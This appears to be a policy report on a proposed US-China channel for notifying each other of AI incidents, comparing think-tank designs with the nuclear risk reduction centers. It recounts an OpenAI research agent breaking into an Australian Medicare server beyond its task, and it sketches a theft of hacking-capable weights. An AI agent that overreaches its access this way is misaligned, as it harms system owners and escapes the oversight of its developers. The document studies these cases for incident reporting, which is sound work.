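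The US and Chinese accounts of what the presidents agreed on AI differ. Bessent said the next day that both presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements. Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026) gives a more general account, in which Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. If Beijing confirms Bessent's version, the agreement will go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

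Nothing in these accounts concerns the incident channel. There is also no public record that officials held the separate AI exchange planned for November. A caption on Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese news site Caixin on November 24, still described the exchange as due that month. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, or Bessent may regard the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

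### Who would host the channel

The Chinese commerce ministry said that the September talks on AI took place under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). If nobody moves the channel, it could end up with the US Treasury and China's tariff negotiators. These officials have direct access to their presidents, which would help in an emergency. But they also have to manage a trade truce that runs only until January 10, 2027, and their usual work does not prepare them to read a technical report about a runaway AI system.

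In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of their research written after the Beijing summit, Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, suggest putting the channel in an "AI Risk Reduction Center" instead. Its director would come from the State Department and its deputy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact with the companies that build the most advanced models. They model this pairing on the nuclear center, whose deputy is an active-duty senior officer, traditionally from the Air Force.

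CAISI already has agreements with major American laboratories to test their models before release. A deputy from CAISI would know whom to call at a company and could tell whether its explanation made sense. The officers who handled the 2013 cyber link lacked this kind of knowledge.

The State Department would bring its experience running the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. It also has a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, which Elmgren and Koh expect to deal with AI models that are good at hacking. The department could probably save money by having its existing watch officers handle AI messages too.

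Elmgren and Koh suggest that the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, staff the Chinese side together. The ministry has a suitable official in Sun Xiaobo, who heads its arms control department, coordinates its work on AI and co-chaired a similar dialogue with Britain. The ministry lacks technical expertise, but the regulator assesses the security of Chinese models before release, so it should know which company built a system and how it works. Elmgren and Koh also consider letting the regulator lead.

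Proponents hope the regulator could pass an incoming warning to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain, which is plausible. Sending a message to the Americans quickly would be harder. An official would want approval from above before admitting a Chinese accident, so party leaders would have to give that approval in advance. The regulator's closeness to those leaders might make approval easier to get, but it could also make junior staff more cautious.

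Elmgren and Koh want civilian hosts because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first. But a civilian office may struggle with military incidents. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese military network. Washington's warning would reach the foreign ministry or the internet regulator, and somebody there would have to get it to officers who might already be preparing a response. The Norwegian notice of 1995 was lost at this same step.

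In a separate plan from the same institute, Godek and Elmgren include the militaries from the start. They propose a standing dialogue with a coordinating group and several subgroups, in which technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives would cover both military and civilian matters. Existing defense channels would handle military AI that acts in the physical world, such as drones and ships.

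Including industry would depart from the 1987 model, in which governments owned every weapon that the centers reported on. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, considered the private sector a key element missing from the American proposal. Companies would not need to take part in the channel itself, but its staff would need a contact at each large laboratory whom they could phone at night.

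Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, is less concerned about the host. The hotline he proposes would cover civilian and military AI systems. The two governments could build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on existing ones, which would be the quickest option. Elmgren and Koh object that nobody on the existing lines has the expertise to explain an AI incident or judge how serious it is. They also consider those lines too slow, citing the 48 hours' notice required for the Defense Telephone Link, although that requirement does not apply in a crisis.

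### Hours and routine traffic

None of these plans specifies a 24-hour watch, which an incident channel would need because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington. A warning sent at noon from one capital would arrive around midnight in the other, when an office with ordinary hours would be closed. The American side could use the nuclear center's watch. China may have no comparable office, in which case it would have to create one or add the work to an existing duty desk.

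Night staff also need work to do when there is no emergency. Elmgren and Koh want "regular non-emergency exchanges" to keep the channel in working order, and Godek and Elmgren want the two sides to routinely share information about AI risks, incidents and domestic rules. Kelly and colleagues agree more generally that Washington and Beijing should be used to talking before a crisis. The nuclear centers got this practice through arms treaties, but there is no such treaty for AI.

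Ruhl makes the most specific suggestion, which is that the two countries notify each other of new military systems that use AI and of major AI training runs, the long computations in which a company builds a new model. He compares this to the launch notices in the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. When he wrote, an executive order required American companies to tell the US government about large training runs, so it would have had the information to pass on. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

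A company plans a training run well ahead and knows when it will begin, as a government does with a missile test, so a duty officer could send a notice without having to judge anything. But the notice would do little for the sender, because nobody is likely to mistake a training run for an attack. It would mostly reveal to a rival how fast the sender was moving, which makes it more like a New START data report than a launch notice. Governments have been much quicker to stop sending data reports than launch notices.

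Notices about military systems would be easier to justify. If the US Navy planned its first large exercise with autonomous boats near the Chinese coast, advance notice could keep a Chinese captain from misreading an odd maneuver. But both militaries like to keep new systems secret, which is an obstacle to such notices.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose frequent meetings instead, at which technical experts from government agencies would compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and how they reduce the risks they find. The meetings would begin with three kinds of risk: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. This is close to what Bessent said he expected from the November exchange. The meetings would help experts get to know one another, which the officials who handled cyber incidents between Washington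 and Moscow never managed to do, but they would not train a duty officer to translate an urgent message at night.

An easy first step would be to copy the nuclear centers' line tests, which an AI line could run from its first day without either side revealing anything. Occasional practice messages about invented incidents would show whether warnings reached the right engineer or general. But tests and drills can't replace real exchanges, and a government that wanted to save money might drop them after a few quiet years.

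### Legal form

The 1987 agreement required a few notices and left everything else optional. Elmgren and Koh would make the whole AI channel voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, but they want both governments to recognize it formally and provide for its renewal. Ruhl would go further with an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" that could include notification clauses.

A voluntary channel has a much better chance of being built soon. Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead, and in Shenzhen he spoke against global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But a voluntary AI channel with no routine business could easily end up as little used as the 2013 cyber link.

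The renewal provision is also risky because a deadline would give either side a regular chance to demand something in return for continuing. The 1988 launch agreement has no end date, so neither government has ever had to decide whether to renew it. An AI channel could also have no end date and still be voluntary.

MacCarthy and Schonander want no agreement of this kind. They propose that the two sides share what they know and that each then act for its own reasons, without waiting for the other. Their model is the Lima statement. Biden and Xi negotiated when and where to announce it, but neither made his policy depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander criticize two more ambitious ideas. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, hopes the talks will limit what each country may develop, and Triolo suggested a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines. The pair thought Triolo's idea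 was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase of talks.

Ten weeks after the authors published this, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up an incident channel. The authors underestimated what the presidents were willing to announce, but they may still be right about what the two bureaucracies can deliver. Their own plan also left some room for urgent contact, because the two sides might commit to contacting each other between meetings when something extraordinary happened.

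Analysts also disagree about whether the two countries must trust each other first. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that the substance would come only after the two sides had built trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argued that an alert system requires only that both sides admit they share certain vulnerabilities. He would start with named contact points, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. The nuclear centers partly support Sun's view, since Washington and Moscow still exchange launch notices though they trust each other very little. But the two governments founded the centers when relations were improving.

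The table compares the designs with the nuclear centers and with what the two governments have announced.

| Design | Host | Staffing hours | Routine traffic | Legal form | Closeness to the 1987 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | State Department; Soviet, later Russian, defense ministry | 24 hours in Washington | Treaty notices and line tests | Agreement with no end date; some notices compulsory | – |
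| Channel announced in September 2026 | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Mentioned in each side's summit statement | Not yet clear |
| Ruhl's hotline | A new line or the existing ones | Not specified | Possible notices of training runs and new military systems | Agreement modeled on the one of 1971 | Fairly low for the line; higher for the advance notices |
| Elmgren and Koh's channel | State Department with CAISI; foreign ministry with the internet regulator | Not specified | Regular non-emergency exchanges | Formal but voluntary, with renewal | High for staffing; lower for duties |
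| Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | Coordinating group with civilian and military subgroups | Regular meetings | Information on risks, incidents and domestic rules | Standing mechanism based on the maritime talks | Moderate |
| MacCarthy and Schonander's exchange | Technical agencies, with senior officials present | Regular meetings | Testing methods and safety practices | None; each side acts for its own reasons | Low |

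### Bargaining over access

Some Americans worry that China will ask for something in return for taking part, as Elmgren and Koh acknowledge it has done with earlier arrangements. This time Beijing might want access to Mythos, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. By July the program had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. China would also like to buy better chips, so it might ask for those too.

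Elmgren and Koh reply that neither side has a reason to use the channel as leverage if both believe they need it about equally. They see signs that the two governments' fears are converging. The Trump administration tightened its oversight of advanced models after Mythos. Xi has warned of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, has warned that others could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation.

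These are good signs that Chinese leaders worry about AI accidents, but Beijing could still seek concessions in return for the channel. In 2022 China suspended climate talks to punish Washington over Taiwan, although it had as much reason as anyone to worry about the climate. Beijing may be more likely to bargain if it thinks Washington wants the channel more than it does. The United States proposed the channel, and Bessent has talked about it in public far more than his Chinese counterparts have.

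MacCarthy and Schonander would deal with the problem by keeping export controls and access to American models off the agenda. They also advise Washington not to use the talks to push China away from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies. Their advice is sound but hard to follow while AI is part of a trade negotiation, where officials swap one concession for another. A host outside the Treasury and the commerce ministry would make the separation more credible.

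So far the dispute over chips has not stopped the leaders from discussing AI. The US Commerce Department announced new restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. A stronger test of whether the dispute will hinder the channel will come when China is asked to name an office and staff it.

### Leaks and false reassurance

A warning about an AI accident has to include some technical detail, which the receiver may be able to exploit. Mistrust on this point is already high. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying the output of American models to train their own, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The Chinese government called the accusation groundless. Under Elmgren and Koh's plan, American warnings could go to the agency that regulates those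 companies.

Under the proposals, the channel would carry only facts about the incident, not intelligence or arguments over blame, and would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state. These limits would help, but Washington and Beijing would each still have to assume that the other country's developers might eventually see whatever it sent. A technical deputy could decide which details the other side needs to stop a system and which would only help it build a better one.

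The meetings that MacCarthy and Schonander favor may be harder to protect than incident notices, because experts who explain how they test a model for hacking ability may also reveal how to bring that ability out. An incident notice can be short, and staff can check it line by line before sending it, whereas a two-day conversation between specialists is much harder to control.

The channel might also make people feel safer than they are. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. Harjani expects a notification system to have little effect on competition between companies and doubts that governments would use it effectively. Ruhl answers that a hotline is only one layer of defense. It helps contain an accident after other precautions have failed, and he does not offer it as a reason to relax them. Elmgren and Koh add that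 the channel would cost little and that waiting for better domestic incident reporting could take too long.

A more immediate danger is that a message sent in good faith turns out to be wrong. For example, a company could tell Washington that it has shut down a runaway system, and Washington could pass this on to Beijing while a copy is still running on a rented server. President Johnson had a similar problem in 1967, when he used the hotline to vouch for Israel's conduct. An AI center needs someone on duty with enough technical knowledge to ask how a company knows its system is contained, and enough authority to keep the word "contained" out of messages until the company answers.

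## What an AI incident notice would need

A launch notice works because a launch is easy to recognize and count, the sender owns the missile and chooses the date, and the receiver can check the notice by radar. All three conditions would be harder to meet for an AI incident notice.

### Deciding what to report

American officials have described the threshold for an alert in at least two ways. In September the proposal covered AI incidents that "could threaten national security", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). By November Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving each country's own models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that he gave no start date and no details of how alerts would work. An officer on the night shift would have to ask someone more senior before applying either wording, a delay that preauthorized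 notices avoid.

Christopher LaRoche made a related criticism in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes's summary, he argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one, so either could mistake a technical event for an attack. Agreeing on the response may be harder than agreeing on the criteria. A radar crew with a launch notice compares it with the missile on the screen. If Beijing learned that an American company's AI agent was inside a ministry's network, its technicians could cut the connection, watch the agent or wait for the company's advice, and the two governments have not agreed which of these Washington should expect.

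Elmgren and Koh offer the most precise definition of an AI incident so far. An event counts if an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior "endangers human life or property" and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. They also propose three tiers, which set when the two sides use the channel and how it works in each case.

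The tiers draw on a distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. A description of how a company tests its models might need no deadline, a break-in that has ended might need a notice within a day, and a system that is still doing damage might need an immediate call. Tiers would let an unsure officer send a low-level message without declaring an emergency, but a government that wanted to play down an incident could put it in the lowest tier.

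A June 2026 incident shows how much the wording matters. An OpenAI agent broke into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website with data on health programs. OpenAI and the Australian government both say there is no evidence that it reached personal Medicare or patient records, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). The break-in falls short of Elmgren and Koh's definition because it did not require an urgent, large-scale response. But if the server had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would certainly have wanted to know about the break-in.

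A list of specific events would be easier to apply than a test of how serious something is. It might require a notice when:

- a company's AI system enters a government computer or critical infrastructure in the other country without permission
- someone steals the weights of an unreleased advanced model, meaning the numbers that make up the trained system
- a military vehicle steered by AI stops responding to its operators near the other country's forces

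The table applies the different thresholds to the Australian case and to a theft of weights that has not yet harmed anyone.

| Threshold | Break-in at the Medicare service | Stolen weights, not yet used |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | No | Arguable; clearly yes once copies spread |
| Possible threat to national security (American proposal, September) | Arguable | Probably |
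| Serious incident involving a country's own model (Bessent, November) | Arguable | Probably |
| List of specific events | Yes | Yes |

Such a list would miss events nobody had imagined, so the two governments would still need unscheduled messages for those. The list would also need counting rules. The break-in at Hugging Face in July involved 700 agents, which could mean one notice or 700. One notice for each victim would be manageable, and later messages could cite the first, as New START's forms did.

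Elmgren and Koh suggest borrowing terms for a standard form from existing work, such as the OECD's common reporting framework and the public AI Incident Database. Drafting the form would have some value even before anyone used it. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) thinks that short, formatted messages could force governments to start working through the technical and organizational questions they have left open.

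### The company usually knows first

Al-Sayed points out that in arms control, the government that took an action also produced, understood and sent the information about it. With AI, the facts are usually in a company's records. Bessent said on "The Axios Show" that the American government's reviews of new models are voluntary, though it reserves the right to step in (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Al-Sayed notes that some recent break-ins became known only because the companies reported themselves.

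Sometimes the victim has to work out what happened. Hugging Face investigated the July break-in using GLM 5.2, an open-source Chinese model, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). It had first tried leading models from other providers, but their safeguards blocked analysis of the malicious code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. Before an emergency, the technical staff of an AI center would need to arrange access to tools that allow this work.

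It can also be unclear which country should report an incident. According to Brown, Bessent said in the Axios interview that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. If each government reported only on its own country's models, Beijing would have had to report a leak it might not have known about, even though an American company had the evidence. In such a case, a rule that whoever has the evidence sends the notice would work better.

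Open-source models raise the same problem more often. A missile has one owner, but anyone can download an open-source model and run it without its developer knowing. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese model to attack an American port, the Chinese developer might have nothing to report. "Its own models" would therefore have to mean systems that a country's companies operate, which excludes copies run by anyone else. Bessent said these copies can be "80%, 90% as powerful" as American models and come without safeguards, so excluding them would leave a large gap in what gets reported.

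### Laws that could supply a center with reports

California and New York have passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models must tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue 72 hours to report an incident.

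California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers a theft of weights or a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The Medicare break-in would probably not have qualified. Reports go to California, which may pass them to the federal government but need not, so a center in the State Department could miss an incident that state officials already knew about.

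China's rules set much shorter deadlines but put the duty to report on the organization whose network is affected. Under measures on cybersecurity incidents that took effect in November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators have four. A Chinese power company would have to report a break-in by an AI agent, but the company that built the agent might not have to if its own network was unharmed. China's 2025 emergency plan also names AI security incidents, though such plans mainly set out how officials should organize a response.

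Because of these differences, the first message over the channel would often be a question from Beijing rather than a notice from Washington. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing could hear of it within hours, while the developer might have days or weeks to report it in the United States, if it had to report it at all. Such a question would resemble the cyber inquiries of 2013 more than a launch notice, and the American center would need a way to get an answer from the developer overnight.

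Elmgren and Koh would open a channel without waiting for better reporting rules, but Al-Sayed calls a center pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. Al-Sayed's claim seems too strong, because OpenAI told Australia about the break-in even though no Australian AI law required it to. Still, a center that relied on voluntary reports would receive them only when companies chose to send them, and OpenAI sent this one four weeks after its security team had recorded the incident.

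### When the clock should start

A launch notice comes at least 24 hours before the launch, but an AI incident notice has to come after the incident, so the two governments would have to choose when the deadline for sending it begins. It could begin when the incident happens, when the company discovers it or when the government hears of it.

The deadline for companies should probably run from when they discover the incident. A deadline that ran from the incident itself would be unfair when nobody had noticed anything, and one that ran from when the government learned of it would give governments a reason not to ask. The government could have a separate, much shorter deadline, perhaps an hour or two, for passing the company's report on.

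Even this would be too slow for the worst cases. Security experts from both countries have warned that if an AI system disrupted nuclear command or carried out a military-style cyber operation, either government might have only minutes to judge whether it was under attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Al-Sayed adds that US nuclear policy, as set out in 2022, leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with very grave effects, which could include cyberattacks.

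In those minutes, nobody could gather enough facts for a full notice. The sender could first issue a short alert stating which system is involved, that the sender's government did not order the action, and whom to call, then send the details later. Both governments would have to approve the alert's format in advance.

### Telling a true notice from a false one

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the agreed channel has no means of enforcement or verification, and classifies it as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. No inspectors verify launch notices either, but countries can check them with radar. For AI incident notices, the closest equivalent is the receiver's own computer records.

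The link would confirm who sent the message, provided the encryption held. OpenAI's warning to Australia lacked this confirmation because it was emailed to an address anyone could write to.

The receiver could then check the part of the account that concerns its own machines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the email, in which OpenAI wrote that its agent had managed to "create and read back a small test file on the server". Technicians can easily test a claim like this by looking for the file or for traces of it in the server's logs. A notice that gives times, addresses and file names is therefore much more useful than one that gives only an apology.

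The receiver could not tell from the logs why the agent was there, whether anyone had ordered the break-in, or whether the agent had entered other networks. To find out, the receiver would depend on the sender's word and on outsiders such as security firms, cloud companies and other victims.

Partial notices are probably a more common danger than false ones. OpenAI's public account mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on September 24 that the agent had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown noted that OpenAI's account did not confirm this, but the private email, sent two weeks earlier, had mentioned the test file. The company most likely wrote a shorter version for the public. Between rivals, an omission like this could look like concealment, so each side should see the other's public statement before its release.

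An honest sender may also not know everything that happened. OpenAI told the Australians it had "found no evidence" that the agent reached personal information, but it had found the break-in only through a review spanning billions of training and evaluation runs. A good form would separate what the company has confirmed, what it has looked for and not found, and what it has not yet checked. START I made a similar allowance for missiles lost in accidents.

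A government could also lie by reporting an attack it had ordered as an accident, or by sending a false warning to see which offices reacted and how fast. The best protection is to write notices that the receiver can safely act on without believing them. Blocking an address or closing a software flaw does little harm, even if the explanation is false. The sender should never ask the receiver to install a program or open a connection, because a hostile government could use either to break into the receiver's systems.

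Repeated notices would give each side a record to judge the other by. If Beijing found that ten American notices matched its own logs, it would have some reason to trust the eleventh. But a government might be honest about small incidents and lie about a large one. Godek and Elmgren propose that the two countries consult after an incident and review it together, which would at least expose mistakes and make a lie harder to maintain.

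### The Medicare break-in, hour by hour

Emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament in November, and summarized by Information Age, document this incident in detail. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, it found a way to make the Medicare service's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) follows Albanese in giving the date as June 18, which it still was in the United States.

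OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, September 10.

Suppose the server had belonged to a Chinese ministry, and the United States and China each had a center like those in the 1987 agreement, staffed by a technical deputy and a duty officer. The same moment would have been 12:42 p.m. on Wednesday in Washington and 12:42 a.m. on Thursday in Beijing. The right-hand column of the table is invented, and its times are rough guesses.

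| Time since OpenAI's message | What happened in Australia | What a center could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | The email reached an inbox for tip-offs from the public | The American duty officer takes OpenAI's call |
| 1 hour | Nobody had noticed the email | The technical deputy asks what the agent did, whether it has stopped and how the company knows |
| 2 hours | Nobody had noticed the email | Washington sends the form, and the Beijing operator confirms that it has arrived |
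| 4 hours | Nobody had noticed the email | Beijing translates it and wakes the ministry's security staff |
| 12 hours | Nobody had noticed the email | The ministry has taken the page offline and is searching its logs |
| 36 hours | Staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox | Beijing sends questions, and Washington gets answers from OpenAI |
| 4 days | Staff began checking that the flaw was real, after a weekend | Washington sends an update citing the first notice |
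| 5 days | Staff confirmed the flaw with help from specialists | The ministry repairs the server |
| 9 days | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials had been told | The two sides arrange a review |

The center would have saved most of the nine days, mainly because someone there would have had the job of reading the message when it arrived and would have known which official to wake.

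But those nine days were only a tenth of the 92 that passed between the break-in and the day the prime minister's office heard about it. Up to 54 days went by before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another 29 before it told anyone in Canberra. A center would not have shortened these 83 days. New York's 72-hour deadline, if it had applied and had run from August 12, would have brought the report forward by 26 days, and California's 15-day deadline by two weeks. No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, which depended on how well OpenAI monitored its own agents.

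The form would have been fairly easy to complete, because OpenAI's email described how the agent got in, what it had read and created, and what the review had not found, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The most important addition would be a plain statement of whether the agent was still running. The form should also list other targets, since the agent had tried another Australian agency before the Medicare service.

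A notice might not have kept the incident quiet. The documents show that Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before they were ready. Albanese later called it a "hack," and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that he criticized the company's response. A Chinese government with the same facts could have treated the break-in as an accident in private but as an attack in public. The confidentiality rule in the 1987 agreement would therefore be worth copying, though neither side could enforce it.

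OpenAI seems to have recognized the need for better arrangements. About two weeks after emailing the tip-off inbox, it called on governments and infrastructure operators worldwide to set up "secure channels of communication" about threats and vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

### A hypothetical theft of model weights

In a hypothetical case, a criminal gang steals the weights of an unreleased American model that is very good at breaking into computers. The gang can then run the model on its own machines and remove its safeguards.

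- **Hour 0.** It is 8 p.m. on a Friday in San Francisco, 11 p.m. in Washington and noon on Saturday in Beijing. The company's monitoring software flags a very large transfer of data.
- **Hour 5.** Engineers confirm that someone has copied the weights with an employee's stolen password. The company calls the FBI and CAISI. A ransom demand arrives, and nothing points to a foreign government.
- **Hour 8.** CAISI's deputy at the American center drafts a notice to Beijing. Because no agreement requires one, the draft goes to senior officials.
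- **Hours 8 to 30.** The officials argue. Some want to warn China. Others fear that Chinese intelligence agencies would start looking for the stolen copy.
- **Hour 30.** The gang's copy, running on rented servers in several countries, begins attacking hospitals and payment systems in both the United States and China.
- **Hour 31.** Washington sends a notice giving the theft, the addresses of the servers and a telephone number. It states that no American agency is operating the model.
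- **Hour 32.** The Beijing center has confirmed receipt, translated the notice and passed on the addresses. Technicians begin to block them.

The center works well from hour 31, but by then 23 hours have passed since the first draft. The theft is much harder to report than the Medicare break-in because the warning could do harm. A government that receives a launch notice cannot take the missile, but one that receives a notice of stolen weights learns that something extremely valuable is within reach of anyone who can find it.

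The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a short first alert. At hour 8, the sender would report only that an advanced model was outside its owner's control and what kind of attack to expect, leaving out the company, the model and any information about the copy's location. Chinese hospitals would then have had 22 hours to prepare. Chinese agencies might well guess which company had lost its model, but they could also learn of the theft from the gang, which would have a strong reason to advertise what it was selling.

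State law would not settle the argument in Washington. Under California's definition, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident until someone was hurt. A 72-hour deadline would expire almost two days after the attacks began.

Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the notice, since a government using its own model to attack China might claim that criminals had stolen it. The attacks on American hospitals, the ransom demand and an offer to help shut down the servers would support Washington's account but not prove it. Blocking the addresses would make sense whether or not Beijing believed it.

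A duty to report stolen weights would also fall unevenly. MacCarthy and Schonander note that nearly all of China's models are open source, so there are often no secret weights to steal. The United States would promise to report embarrassing thefts from its companies but receive few such reports in return. American negotiators might therefore ask for something else, such as a notice when a Chinese developer learns that someone has used its open model in a serious attack.

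### Messages for ordinary days

Neither case would probably happen often enough to keep staff in practice. Several kinds of routine message could provide that practice, and each would reveal something to the other side.

| Message | What staff would practice | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the line | Operating the equipment | Only that somebody is on duty |
| Exercise with an invented incident | Translating, asking questions and finding the right official | How quickly the receiver reacts, and what the sender worries about |
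| Report on an incident that is already public | Using the form and its technical terms | Little, unless the sender adds unpublished details |
| Statement that nothing reportable has happened | Collecting information from companies | How much the government knows about its own companies |
| Notice of a planned evaluation | Sending a real notice by a deadline | When companies test their models and for which abilities |

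Exercises would be the most useful of these for an emergency. The two sides could use the Medicare case as a script, with the names changed, and measure how long the server's address took to reach the right engineer. Washington could limit an exercise to the centers and a few willing agencies to avoid showing Beijing its real emergency plans. One practice message a week from each side would come to about 100 a year, a twentieth of the traffic under New START.

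Reports on public incidents would be the easiest to start with. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. If officers at both ends described the same incident on the same form, they would soon learn whether the two governments meant the same thing by "agent", "contained" or "loss of control".

The two nuclear test treaties still seem to produce notices every year stating that nothing has happened. To sign a similar statement about AI, an official would have to ask each large AI company whether it had anything to report. OpenAI's review had found the Medicare break-in by August 12. If a statement had been due at the end of that month, an official would have had to ask OpenAI ten days before the company wrote to Canberra. A false statement would also be embarrassing when the truth came out.

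Notices of planned evaluations come closest to launch notices. An evaluation tests what a model can do, sometimes including how well it can break into computers. MacCarthy and Schonander already want the two countries to compare their testing methods. A notice would be narrower, giving the dates of a test, the kind of ability under test and a number to call if something went wrong. If an agent under test strayed into a Chinese network, the technicians there would have a possible innocent explanation. Unlike Ruhl's proposed notices of training runs, this notice would protect the sender.

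Such notices would have to be selective, because companies run far too many evaluations to announce them all. But the agent that entered the Medicare service was researching health spending, which nobody would have thought to announce as dangerous. Notices could be limited to tests of hacking ability on models connected to the internet, though a company could often avoid the need for a notice by disconnecting the model.

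For everything else, the two sides could exchange lists of the network addresses that their largest AI companies use for internal agents and update them every six months, as the parties to the arms treaties did with their data. Technicians who noticed an unfamiliar connection could look up its address and call the center within minutes. But the lists would also give a rival's hackers targets, and an intelligence agency could try to route its attacks through a listed address so that they looked like a company's accident. The companies would probably resist giving such a list even to their own government, so each center might do better to keep its own country's list private and answer questions about individual addresses.
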